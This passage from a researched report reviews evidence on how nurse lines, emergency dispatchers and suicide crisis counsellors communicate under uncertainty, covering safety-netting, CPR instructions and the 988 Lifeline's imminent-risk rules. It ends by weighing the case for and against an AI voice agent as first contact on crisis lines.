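Much of that difference came from age and existing illness. After adjusting for those, and for sex, the reason for the call and who was calling, the odds of admission were still 3.1 times as high for the most worried callers as for the least worried (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.0). Callers who answered "4" had almost the same odds as those who answered "5". The rating would be a crude warning sign, since nearly nine in ten of the most worried callers had no such stay. Two-thirds of callers didn't take part, and the paper doesn't claim that the rating would make triage more precise.

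Showing call-takers the caller's worry rating also had no clear effect on triage. *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial on the same callers, in which the rating appeared on the call-taker's screen for half the calls. Call-takers sent 53.6% of those callers to be seen in person, compared with 52.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was a weak test, because staff often overlooked the rating on a crowded screen. In interviews, several said they didn't need it because they could already hear worry in a caller's intonation, speed and choice of words.

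Call-takers may hear worry better in some callers than in others. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline*, a study of the same kind of rating in calls about children, found that parents with a foreign accent often rated their worry as high, and that call-takers often ignored or interrupted them. Asking callers for a number is clumsy, but it doesn't depend on how well the call-taker can hear worry in a voice.

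A triage call usually leaves parents calmer. In *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever*, parents' worry fell by about one point on average after a phone call and by a similar amount after a video call, though only 42% of parents replied, and they rated their earlier worry from memory after the call. Most parents of feverish children are right to be relieved. For the few whose child is seriously ill, the same relief would be false reassurance, and neither they nor the nurse would know it at the time.

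### Safety-netting: what to watch for and when to call back

Nurses and doctors deal with this mainly by safety-netting, which means telling callers what to watch for, and when and how to seek help again. A nurse might tell the father whose daughter has a fever and a rash, "If the rash stops fading when you press it, or she gets hard to wake, call 999 straight away." The nurse still doesn't know whether the child has a virus or meningitis, but the two illnesses tend to look different after a few hours, and the father will be there to see it. He knows which signs to check for and what to do if they appear, and doesn't need to understand the odds.

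*Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 96 phone consultations, recorded in 2023 and 2024, with family doctors at seven practices in south-west England. The doctors gave safety-netting advice in 58 of the consultations (60%), and for 72 of the 166 problems that patients raised.

The advice was often vague, and 60 of the 93 instances included no timescale. About a quarter used weak wording, such as "you could come back", and a similar share used strong wording, such as "must" or "should". When doctors gave the advice while planning treatment with the patient, they usually named a particular symptom or a deadline. When they gave it as the call was ending, they mostly said something like "if it gets worse, come back". In about a quarter of instances, the patient resisted the advice or gave a reply that didn't fit it.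 Only four consultations included anything in writing.

Edwards and colleagues also asked patients whether the doctor had told them what to do if the problem got worse or didn't improve. Of the 55 patients whose recordings contained such advice, 38 (69%) remembered it. Of the 35 whose recordings contained none, 13 (37%) still said they had received it. A patient's report of being given advice is therefore only modest evidence that it was given. The question also covered only whether there had been advice. Which symptom to look for and how long to wait are harder to remember, so the share of patients who could recall enough to act on the advice is probably lower.

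The patients were volunteers with an average age of 64, calling a practice that held their records. In 77% of the consultations the doctor arranged some follow-up, such as an appointment or a blood test, which gives a second chance to catch a mistake. A nurse on a public advice line will often never hear from the caller again. Safety-net advice therefore matters more on these lines, and the person who has to act on it may be frightened, or looking after the patient on someone else's behalf.

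### Saying "I'm not sure"

Clinicians can give safety-netting advice without admitting any doubt, and most do. Cox and colleagues, in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, gave 36 hospital doctors written cases with an unclear diagnosis and asked what they would tell a typical patient. Across 108 of these encounters, the researchers counted 78 instances of safety-netting. The doctors varied widely in how much detail they gave, even on identical cases. Most told the patient to return if symptoms worsened or new warning signs appeared, but they rarely explained that this was because the diagnosis might be wrong.

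Some of the doctors feared that saying so would make patients anxious or bring them back for visits and tests they didn't need. The doctors were telling an interviewer what they would say, and they may be more or less open with a real patient. The worry about unneeded return visits has some force on a busy advice line, because every unnecessary call makes other callers wait longer.

Stating uncertainty outright can also reduce trust. In an experiment by Bhise and colleagues (2018), summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, American parents each read one of three randomly assigned accounts of a doctor seeing a sick child. In the first, the doctor said outright that they were "not sure" of the diagnosis. In the second, the doctor listed several illnesses it might be, and in the third, the doctor named the most likely ones. Parents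 who read the first account thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less satisfied than parents who read either of the indirect versions.

The result for adherence is similar. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a 2022 systematic review, reports that patients were more likely to follow treatment when doctors listed possible diagnoses than when they stated the uncertainty explicitly. The review cites only one study for this. It was a vignette experiment, so it measured only what parents expected they would do, without a sick child in front of them or a voice to listen to.

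The case for candour comes mostly from diagnoses that went wrong. Another review, *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, describes research with patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Their family doctors had often given them a harmless working diagnosis without mentioning what else it could be. Someone who believes they have an answer has less reason to think a new symptom matters, and can wait days or months before seeking help again. A caller who has heard "it's just a stomach infection" may likewise put off a second call for hours. Such accounts can't show how often candour would have helped, since they leave out everyone whose harmless diagnosis was correct.

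Patients disagree about how much uncertainty a doctor should voice. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people compared videos of a doctor who voiced more or less uncertainty. Some found words such as "likely" and "unlikely" more honest, while a few thought the more open doctor lacked confidence. Some who preferred the more open version expected it to make patients more likely to act on safety-netting advice, but some who preferred the less open version said they would have felt able to return after that consultation too.

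Bhise's experiment doesn't support hiding doubt, though it is sometimes read as an argument for it. The two doctors who kept the parents' trust also disclosed uncertainty, by saying what the illness might be. A nurse who says "I'm not sure what this is" gives the caller nothing to act on. "This is most likely a stomach bug, but gallstones can start the same way, so ring back if the pain hasn't eased by ten o'clock" is just as honest and explains why the deadline matters. On the evidence so far, the second kind of sentence is the better choice for a nurse.

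It is still uncertain whether this would work by phone. Parents read those sentences on a screen, and a hesitant voice could make "most likely" sound like "I'm not sure". None of these studies shows whether hearing about the doubt makes people ring back sooner when they should. Cox and colleagues list that as an open question, along with how much anxiety hearing about the doubt would cause.

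## Emergency dispatch: firm instructions on incomplete information

A nurse who is unsure can tell the caller what to watch for and when to ring back, but an emergency call-taker often can't wait to see how the patient does. Dispatch protocols therefore specify in advance what the call-taker should do when she is unsure. The clearest example is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The call-taker can't check for a pulse, but she may still tell the caller to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). For an untrained caller, that means pushing hard and fast on the middle of the chest until a crew arrives.

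### Two questions and a default action

When a woman rings because her husband has fallen in the kitchen, the call-taker asks whether he is conscious and whether he is breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the call-taker treats it as a cardiac arrest and immediately gives CPR instructions. He might have had a seizure or taken an overdose, but the call-taker doesn't have to weigh how likely each explanation is, because the protocol prescribes the same action for anyone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

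Current guidelines all take this approach. Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support*, tell rescuers to assume cardiac arrest if there is any doubt. The American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025) and Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* also tell them to assume cardiac arrest when someone is unresponsive and breathing abnormally. The previous European guidelines told bystanders to check for abnormal breathing before calling. Bystanders should now call as soon as they find someone unresponsive and check the breathing while they wait for an answer, so more of them will reach the call-taker before they know whether the person is breathing normally.

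The two questions catch nearly all arrests if the answers are accurate, but Smyth and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies in which the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised ranged from 46% to 98%. A later review found that the hardest part of recognising an arrest was establishing whether the patient was breathing normally, according to the American Red Cross' *Dispatcher/Telecommunicator-Assisted CPR*. None of the alternatives in that review, such as having the caller put a hand on the patient's stomach, did better than the two questions, though no randomised trial had compared them.

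Anything that delays the questions about consciousness and breathing also delays CPR. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), from the international committee that reviews resuscitation research, describes one such delay, in which the call-taker pursues the caller's main complaint first. A cardiac arrest can also begin with a brief seizure, which looks like a different emergency. In one study that Smyth and colleagues cite, dispatchers took a median of 130 seconds to identify an arrest when the patient had seizure-like movements, compared with 62 seconds otherwise.

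### Why a wrong guess is acceptable

This default makes sense only if CPR does little harm to someone whose heart is still beating. The American Heart Association considers the risk low, citing several observational studies in which chest compressions on unconscious people who were not in arrest caused no serious harm. Smyth and colleagues accept that the two questions will lead to some unnecessary CPR. Both guidelines make this argument without giving an injury rate, and compressions that cause no serious harm can still cause pain and minor injuries. Researchers look for harms including broken ribs, bleeding and inhaled vomit.

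Waiting is much more dangerous if the heart has stopped. Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues (2025) write in *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* that survival falls by 7% to 10% with each minute that nobody intervenes, and that CPR from a bystander can double or triple survival. An American crew with advanced equipment may take up to seven minutes to arrive, according to *Protocol*, the published plan for a trial of simulation training for 911 dispatchers. Smyth and colleagues report that patients' odds of leaving hospital alive were 1.67 times as high when callers received CPR instructions as when they received none. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the callers who received instructions may have differed in other ways.

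As with the suspected gas leak, the call-taker can be firm about what to do while unsure of the facts, because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. The same reasoning wouldn't justify firmly telling a caller to do something that could badly hurt someone if the guess is wrong, such as dragging an injured driver out of a car that is not on fire.

Callers may not know that the risk is low. ILCOR's *FA 7670 EtD Unintentional injury from CPR* says that many people hesitate to start compressions, even on someone in cardiac arrest, because they worry about seriously injuring a person who is not in arrest. A call-taker who sounds doubtful about starting may confirm that fear.

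### How the opening question shapes the answer

Before the two questions, the call-taker has to find out roughly what has happened, and small changes in wording can alter the caller's answer. The Medical Priority Dispatch System scripts the prompt as "okay, tell me exactly what happened". Call-takers in Perth, Western Australia, changed "what happened" to "what's happened" in about 60% of calls.

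Riou (2017), in *'Tell me exactly what's happened'*, examined 188 emergency calls about paramedic-confirmed cardiac arrests. Some callers gave a report that stated the problem directly, such as "my husband's collapsed". Others gave a narrative, which might describe earlier events before reaching the collapse. The odds of a report were about four times as high when the call-taker asked "what's happened" as when they asked "what happened" (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.3). This is probably because "what's happened" asks about the present situation, while "what happened" invites a story about the past.

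The study was observational, but call-takers had usually heard little from the caller by that point, so they had less chance to fit their wording to the person. That makes the result somewhat more believable than it would be for wording later in the call.

Some callers state the problem before the call-taker asks for it. Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) studied these early announcements. Callers who have already said that someone isn't breathing tend to hear the scripted prompt, "tell me exactly what happened", as a request for something more. They may not repeat the vital fact, and it can get lost. Some call-takers instead repeated what the caller had said, and callers treated this as a request for confirmation. A call-taker might say, "So he's collapsed and he's not breathing?" This lets the caller correct a misunderstanding before the call-taker gives instructions based on it.

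### "Yes, but he's gasping"

In the first minutes after the heart stops, many patients take slow, irregular gasps, called agonal breathing, that don't move enough air to keep them alive. The American Heart Association estimates that this occurs in up to 40% to 60% of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Because agonal breathing usually means that the heart stopped recently, these patients have a better chance of survival if someone starts CPR at once, but the gasps look like normal breathing to most callers.

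*'She's sort of breathing'* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) examined how callers describe a patient's breathing during cardiac arrest. It analysed 176 Perth calls from 2014 and 2015, all for arrests that paramedics had confirmed. The study deliberately included roughly equal numbers of calls in which the call-taker had and had not recognised the arrest. It then sorted callers' answers to the scripted question "is he/she breathing?". A plain yes was an answer such as "she is". A qualified yes included a reservation, such as "yes but gasping", "yep just" or "sort of".

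| Caller's answer | Calls | Call-taker entered "breathing" | Call-taker recognised the arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes | 63 | 59 | 14 (22%) |
| Qualified yes | 50 | 47 | 18 (36%) |
| Neither yes nor no, such as "I don't know" | 19 | 8 | 15 (79%) |
| No | 44 | 4 | 42 (95%) |

Call-takers entered "breathing" after 94% of the qualified answers, the same share as after a plain yes. They recognised somewhat more of the arrests after a qualified yes, but the difference could be due to chance. They recognised arrests much more often when callers said outright that they didn't know. Perhaps call-takers have to ask again after "I don't know" because they have nothing to enter, whereas after "yes, but" they can record a yes before they hear the qualification.

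The percentages in the last column overstate how often call-takers miss an arrest, because the researchers deliberately included a disproportionate number of missed arrests. They estimated that call-takers in Perth failed to recognise fewer than 15% of arrests. Reweighting the sample so that 15% are missed keeps the answers in the same order, but suggests that by the end of the call, call-takers would recognise about 61% of arrests after a plain yes, 76% after a qualified yes such as "yes, but gasping", and 95% after an answer that was neither yes nor no.

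Callers seem to say "no" only when they feel certain. Of the 44 who said no, just one qualified the answer. Those with doubts tended to say yes first and then describe what worried them. Riou and colleagues link this to a general preference for answering yes-or-no questions with a confirmation, which speakers of American English do about 72% of the time. A caller who says "I think he's breathing" may therefore be much less sure than they sound.

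The exchange about breathing lasted a median of four seconds when call-takers missed the cardiac arrest and seven seconds when they recognised it. Listening for longer might have helped them recognise it, but callers may also have needed more time to describe more alarming breathing. Riou and colleagues recommend training call-takers to listen for anything that follows the "yes", but they had not tested whether this improves recognition.

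The Perth script also asked at this stage only whether the patient was breathing, while the guidelines recommend asking whether the patient is breathing normally. A caller watching someone gasp can truthfully answer yes to the Perth question, even though the breathing isn't normal. Adding "normally" should reduce the problem, but callers who have never seen agonal breathing may still be unsure what counts as normal. According to Smyth and colleagues, the words callers use for agonal breathing include moaning, sighing, gurgling and snorting.

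### Asking, obliging and announcing

Once the call-taker suspects an arrest, she has to get the caller to act. Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *‘We're going to do CPR’*, analysed 424 real calls in which she had recognised the arrest, the caller was with the patient, and paramedics later confirmed the arrest and attempted resuscitation. They compared three ways of introducing CPR:

- After words about willingness, such as "do you want to do CPR?", 43% of callers agreed.
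- After words about obligation, such as "we need to do CPR", 84% agreed.
- After words about the future, such as "we are going to do CPR", 97% agreed.

Sixty-six callers declined at first, and 25 of them (38%) agreed after the call-taker tried again. The other 41 apparently never agreed. CPR did not take place in about 15% of all the calls, or roughly 64, so something other than an outright refusal must have prevented it in about 20 of them. For example, a caller may agree but be unable to get a heavy man off the bed, a problem that different wording can't solve.

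Wording may not explain all of the large gap between 43% and 97%, because the call-takers chose their own words. If a caller had already said that she was frail or that the patient was cold, the call-taker might have asked more gently, and the caller might have refused whatever the wording. The softer wording would then look less effective than it is.

Another study shows that dispatchers adapt to the caller. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state* found that they were encouraging and motivating in 62% of calls with emotionally stressed callers, compared with 54% of other calls. They were also assertive in 75% of calls with stressed callers, compared with 67% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. If distressed callers are also harder to persuade, being more assertive with them would make firm wording look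 less effective than it is. The bias in the CPR study could therefore go in either direction.

Call-takers also tend to combine techniques. With a caller who thinks CPR is inappropriate, they might offer encouragement, give a command such as "do this for me", and mention that the ambulance is on its way. A call-taker who says "we're going to do CPR" may also be more skilled in other ways, and those skills could account for some of the phrase's apparent effect.

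Some guidance overstates this evidence. Smyth and colleagues write that changing "do you want to" to "we need to" increased the number of cases in which callers performed CPR. But Riou and colleagues compared whether callers agreed to perform CPR, and the wording was not randomly assigned. The same European guideline also concludes that there is too little evidence to support any specific way of giving CPR instructions.

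Later reviews have not settled the matter. The American Red Cross summarises a 2024 review of 11 ways to improve the instructions. Most had been examined in three studies or fewer, with unclear effects. Training studies usually change several things at once. Imbriaco and colleagues describe one in Kuwait, where the service introduced a one-day course, a simpler protocol and reviews of recorded calls. Dispatchers then recognised arrests earlier and gave CPR instructions more often, but the study can't show how much any particular phrase contributed. A trial that randomly assigned call-takers to say "we need to" or "do you want to" would be more informative, but few emergency services would want their call-takers to use the second phrase.

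Even if wording accounts for most of the gap, the finding is about willingness and authority. None of the three phrases indicates how likely it is that the patient's heart has stopped. "Do you want to do CPR?" leaves the decision to the caller, while "we are going to do CPR" treats it as already made, and "we" implies that the caller won't be alone. So the study gives no reason to hide doubt about the diagnosis. A call-taker could say, "I can't tell for certain if his heart has stopped, but we're going to do CPR." It is unknown whether the first half would make callers less likely to agree. It would also take a couple of seconds to say, and in an arrest that alone may be a reason to leave it out unless the caller asks.

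### When the caller refuses

Callers who resist doing CPR usually give a reason, and different reasons need different replies. *Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2020) examined 65 Australian calls in which the caller at first resisted. Some callers said they couldn't do it, while others gave an opinion about the patient, such as "I think it's too late".

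In the second kind of refusal, the caller makes a claim about what is happening, and only the caller can see the patient. Some call-takers deferred to the claim with replies such as "it's up to you", which did not seem to persuade callers. Explaining the purpose of CPR seemed to work better, as in "this is to help him in the meantime". That reply gives the caller a reason to act without disputing a claim that may be right. These findings come from close analysis of a small number of conversations, so they suggest a promising technique but don't reliably measure its effect.

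A caller's belief that the patient has died can help the call-taker identify a cardiac arrest but make CPR less likely. In one study in ILCOR's data tables, dispatchers recognised the arrest at the outset more often when the caller declared the patient dead. But Imbriaco and colleagues report that 38% of callers who declared the patient dead refused CPR, compared with 10% of other callers. Some of the callers who declared the patient dead will have been right that nothing could be done.

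Call-takers can't always tell how hard to push. In interviews for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, ambulance call-takers described their own ways of encouraging reluctant callers. One reminded callers that "we're doing this together" and that it was fine not to know how. Another described a man who refused to start CPR on a woman in her nineties with lung disease. The call-taker thought he wanted her to die peacefully and accepted his decision. Saying "We are going to do CPR" might have persuaded him, but the outcome would not necessarily have been better.

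### When the firm instruction is wrong

A firm voice can make a mistaken instruction as persuasive as a correct one. The closest evidence comes from calls in which people said "yes, but gasping". Once the call-taker enters "breathing", the software can lead her to questions about another complaint, such as a fall or chest pain, and she may give the advice that follows with complete confidence. In 32 of the 50 calls with a qualified yes, the call-taker did not recognise the arrest. Riou and colleagues did not report what those callers were then told or whether the patients survived, so we don't know whether the misunderstanding harmed them.

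The caller is unlikely to catch the mistake, because he doesn't know that gasping can be a sign of cardiac arrest and may assume that the call-taker took it into account when he mentioned it. Reading his answer back would help only if the call-taker includes the gasping. "So he's breathing?" will probably get another yes, while "So he's gasping?" preserves the doubt about the patient's breathing. A voice agent that stores the answer as yes or no would lose the same detail.

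Nor does the rule to assume an arrest when in doubt protect these patients, since it applies only if the call-taker notices the doubt.

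## Crisis lines: tentative language and uncertain suicide risk

A crisis counsellor has no equivalent of the dispatcher's rule to assume cardiac arrest when in doubt. Unneeded CPR rarely does serious harm, but sending police to someone who doesn't need them can frighten or endanger that person and put them off calling again. Sending nobody can lead to a death. The risk of suicide may also rise or fall while the counsellor is assessing it, partly because of how she speaks to the caller.

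### Why suicide is so hard to predict

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of software designed to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Among people who did not go on to harm themselves or die by suicide, the software correctly labelled 91% to 95% as low risk. Among those who did, it labelled only 45% to 82% as high risk, depending on the outcome and the type of study. Of all the people it labelled high risk, 6% to 17% went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

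Most of the false alarms arise because suicide is rare. Suppose 10,000 people leave hospital after harming themselves and 2% of them, or 200, die by suicide within a year. Spittal and colleagues take this rate from earlier research. A program that flags half of the people who die and 5% of everyone else would flag 100 people who die and 490 who don't. About 17% of its warnings would be right, and it would miss the other 100 deaths. In the general population, about one in a thousand of its warnings would be right.

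Spittal and colleagues conclude that such software is no better than older risk questionnaires and is not accurate enough to decide who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm, instead of sorting patients by predicted risk.

The programs forecast events over periods from a month to more than a year, while a counsellor has to judge the next few hours. She can also learn things that no health record contains, such as what the caller intends to do tonight, but only if he tells her. The review therefore doesn't measure how accurate counsellors are, but it does give good reason to distrust a voice agent that attaches a precise percentage to a caller's risk.

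### Intent can change during the call

A person can go from suicidal thoughts to an attempt within days, hours or even minutes, according to *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*. Many callers are also undecided about whether they want to die. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 people who had called the American line while suicidal. Looking back, 17% said they had definitely wanted to die, 12% said they had definitely wanted to live, and more than 70% placed themselves in between.

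Counsellors often judge that a caller's suicide risk has fallen during the call. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a 2012 study of 491 calls in which counsellors believed the caller was at imminent risk. In 192 of them (39%), the counsellor judged by the end that the risk had fallen enough to make a rescue unnecessary. However, counsellors may overestimate how much callers improve. In another study, by Brian Mishara and colleagues, suicidal urgency fell in only 16% of helpline users, did not change in 76% and seemed to get worse in 8%.

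The two studies covered different callers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But in both, some callers' risk changed enough that an assessment from the first five minutes could be out of date by the end of the call.

### Two uses of tentative speech

Counsellors often use reflections, in which they restate what the caller has said or implied. A counsellor who is unsure what a caller means can do this tentatively: "It sounds as if you feel trapped, is that right?" Only the caller can tell her, and he might reply that he isn't trapped, just exhausted. If she says "You feel trapped", he has less room to correct her, and if he is tired he might let the mistake pass.

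But if the man says he doesn't know whether he will be here tomorrow, a tentative reply such as "maybe you could talk to someone at some point" leaves him to face the danger alone. Even if the counsellor is very unsure whether he means to kill himself, she has no reason to hesitate to ask. The question "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is direct and doesn't assume the answer.

Gentle wording can discourage an honest answer. People tend to confirm what a yes-or-no question suggests, as emergency callers did when they said that a gasping patient was breathing. A caller who is asked "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?" is therefore likely to say no, even if they are.

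The evidence that reflections help is suggestive, and much of it comes from outside crisis lines. In an earlier study of telephone volunteers, Mishara found that among helpers who were fairly directive overall, callers' depression eased more when a larger share of the responses was non-directive. *What Makes Digital Support Effective?* (2023) analysed text chats on online support platforms and linked reflections to improvement in depression, but linked giving information to worse symptoms.

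*Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome* found that therapists who used more reflections and open questions had clients whose symptoms improved more. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more reflections did no better than the others. Reflections may therefore be partly a habit of good therapists and not the reason their clients improve.

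### What researchers heard on live calls

Mishara and colleagues had researchers listen silently to 2,611 calls at 14 centres in the American 1-800-SUICIDE network. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) reports that helpers mostly listened actively and worked through problems with callers, but did not systematically assess suicide risk. Quality varied greatly between centres, and some responses were unacceptable.

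The silent monitoring also picked up 33 suicide attempts in progress. Drapeau reports that helpers sent emergency services in six of those cases, and that eight callers changed their minds. In ten cases, the helper did nothing to start a rescue. So helpers who listened well could still be too tentative about danger. The network wrote guidelines for helping callers at imminent risk in response to these findings.

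The problem persisted after the first guidelines. *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* (2017) reports that, in 241 monitored calls at ten Californian lines, some centres asked about suicide far more consistently than others.

Gould and colleagues interviewed callers to the American line, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said that the call had helped, and 88% said that it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. About 41% had thought about killing themselves again since the call.

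These figures probably overstate how well the service works. Counsellors chose which suicidal callers to invite and excluded anyone they thought needed emergency services, so the interviews leave out the calls in which counsellors and callers were most likely to clash. There was also no comparison group of people who didn't call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, lists nine studies of telephone lines that all found less suicidal distress after the call, but distress often peaks before someone calls and might have eased without the call.

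The links between counsellor behaviour and caller outcomes are more useful for a voice agent. Callers rated how far the counsellor made them feel heard and less alone, treated them as a partner in solving the problem, and helped them explore thoughts of suicide and ways to stay safe. Higher ratings on all three were associated with more help from the call and fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. Each step up the four-step scale for feeling heard and less alone was associated with 24% lower odds of further suicidal thoughts (95% confidence interval 9% to 36%). Leaving with a safety plan had no clear link to later suicidal thoughts, although callers with plans found the call more helpful.

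Grateful callers may rate everything about a counsellor highly, which would explain much of the link between those ratings and how helpful the call was. It would explain less of the link between the ratings and later suicidal thoughts, though people who have felt better since the call may also remember the counsellor more warmly. The interviewers didn't ask about hedges or tone of voice, so the study can't show how tentative a good counsellor sounds.

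### Hedges and check questions in text counselling

The best evidence on hedges comes from text messages. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, analysed 80,885 conversations on an American crisis text service, which asked people afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse. About 19% answered. The researchers compared how the 40 counsellors with the highest share of "better" answers and the 40 with the lowest replied when people opened with nearly identical accounts of their problem.

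| The counsellor's reply contained | More successful counsellors | Less successful counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| A check question, such as "that sounds like..." | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| A check for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| A hedge, such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Thanks for getting in touch | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The more successful counsellors hedged slightly more and used about three times as many check questions, which are similar to the tentative reflections described above. They also checked for suicidal thoughts more often, so being tentative about what someone means evidently doesn't stop a counsellor from raising suicide directly.

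The finding about hedges is easy to overstate. The software recognised hedges by matching words, so it would have counted "maybe you feel trapped" and "maybe call someone" the same way. Hedges were also weak predictors of how a conversation would turn out. Including them in Althoff and colleagues' predictive model raised its score from 0.5 to 0.514, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding check questions raised the score to 0.546, which is still weak.

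Althoff and colleagues also studied ambiguity, which they measured by how few words people used to explain their problem. Conversations that began with a short explanation were less likely to end well. All counsellors tended to answer a short message with a longer one, and successful counsellors' replies were longer still. Some people might write very little because they are too distressed to write more, in which case the difficulty would explain the short message rather than result from it.

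The successful counsellors' replies were also less formulaic, so a voice agent that opens every reply with "it sounds like" might use plenty of check questions without getting the same results. Suicide was the main issue in only about 6% of the conversations. The conversations were also by text, and a reflection that reads as warm could sound doubtful or bored over the phone.

### The 988 rules on imminent risk

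The American 988 Lifeline now has explicit rules for when talking may not be enough. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors at every centre to ask every caller about suicide. The policy was due for review in May 2026, but in late November the Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still listed the 2024 version as in force.

The rules take the counsellor through several steps:

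1. She asks whether the caller has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. She can use her own words, but should ask within roughly the first five minutes.
2. If the caller has had such thoughts, she explores their desire to die, their intent, their capability and any buffers, meaning whatever might protect them.
3. If the caller is at imminent risk or has begun an attempt, she works with them on the least invasive way to keep them safe, such as a safety plan, a trusted relative or a mobile crisis team.
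4. If that fails because the caller can't or won't help to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress, she must request emergency services with or without consent.

The guide that accompanies the policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines a person as being at imminent risk when the centre's staff believe, from what they have learned, that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future if nobody acts. The definition contains no score or percentage, which is sensible because the prediction software performs so poorly, but it leaves a lot to the staff's judgement.

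Centres have used that judgement very differently. Drapeau cites figures from 2007, before the present rules, showing that the share of calls leading to emergency services ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across four centres. The policy is meant to make decisions more consistent by giving counsellors access to a supervisor at all hours. A supervisor must also review every decision to send emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive would have worked.

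When counsellors can't tell how immediate the danger is, they tend to send help. Drapeau describes a study of 172 calls from people worried about someone else. Emergency services became involved in 58% of them, and more often when it was unclear whether a suicide attempt had begun or might begin within hours.

988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) defends intervening without a caller's consent mainly on the grounds that suicidal people are usually ambivalent, and that distress can stop them from seeing other ways to end their pain. By contrast, counsellors on Germany's main crisis line have no duty to start a rescue and no standard risk assessment, according to *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*. That paper doesn't compare the results of the two approaches.

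### What callers are told, and what they fear

The Lifeline publishes its reasons for involving the police and acknowledges that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, leave someone with hospital bills and deter them from seeking help again. Some local centres also publish their own rules. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, for example, commits its counsellors to the least restrictive intervention possible.

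The Lifeline has also long told the public that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Drapeau's figures for one large group of centres, from late 2019 to 2023, come to 2.0% of about two million calls, including those where the caller agreed to the help. Centres recorded the intervention as involuntary in 16,402 calls, or about one in 120 of all calls.

The 2% figure is accurate, but it averages over all callers, including people who are lonely, worried about a friend or in distress without being suicidal. Among callers whom those centres judged to be at imminent risk, about one in four had emergency services sent without their agreement. That figure may matter more to someone who is thinking of suicide. A caller at high risk who takes 2% as their own chance will be falsely reassured.

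Many people already worry about what calling 988 could lead to. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% were concerned that calling would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital and 23% that they could end up in jail. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a campaign report based partly on the experiences of people who have sought help, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. A former crisis line director told Mad in America that the December 2022 version of the policy had dropped the term "active rescue" but worked in much the same way as before.

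The poll measured worry, not how many people avoid calling or hide their suicidal thoughts when they call. The fear could plausibly cause both. A caller who expects the police may be too afraid to tell the truth, so he may answer "no" to the first question. The counsellor may then skip the safety assessment and feel more confident that he is safe because of his false answer.

She can't remove that fear by promising never to call anyone, because the policy may require her to call. She could say, "I'd only send someone without your agreement if I thought your life was in immediate danger and we couldn't find another way." This admits that she might send someone and tells the caller what that decision depends on. It could still make some callers more guarded, and a trial would have to show whether it leads others to say more.

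### Should an AI answer first?

Supporters of AI as first contact can point to rising demand. KFF reports that 988 received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, and nearly 50% more than two years earlier. In a 2025 survey, 89% of call centres had some difficulty getting the resources to hire staff. A voice agent could answer immediately, even during a surge, so fewer callers would wait or hang up.

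It is unclear how much time this would save. KFF reports the share of calls that each state's own centres answer, which ranges from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island, and the unanswered calls go to a backup centre. The time saved would also depend on how often the agent had to pass callers to a human, and researchers can estimate this effect with a queueing model.

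An agent could also be more consistent. It could ask both required questions on every call, and wouldn't avoid them because it was tired or found the subject painful. Given what Mishara and colleagues heard, this is a real advantage, but asking helps only if the caller trusts the listener enough to answer.

That trust is the main argument against AI as first contact. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, callers who felt heard and less alone tended to have better outcomes. All of them had spoken to a human, so the results don't show whether a machine could make callers feel the same way. A caller who has worked up the courage to phone and then hears a synthetic voice might also conclude that nobody was willing to talk to them.

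An agent may also miss indirect statements, especially if it works only from a transcript and can't hear a flat tone or a long pause. But if it treats every ambiguous remark as a sign of danger, it will send police to more people who fear them.

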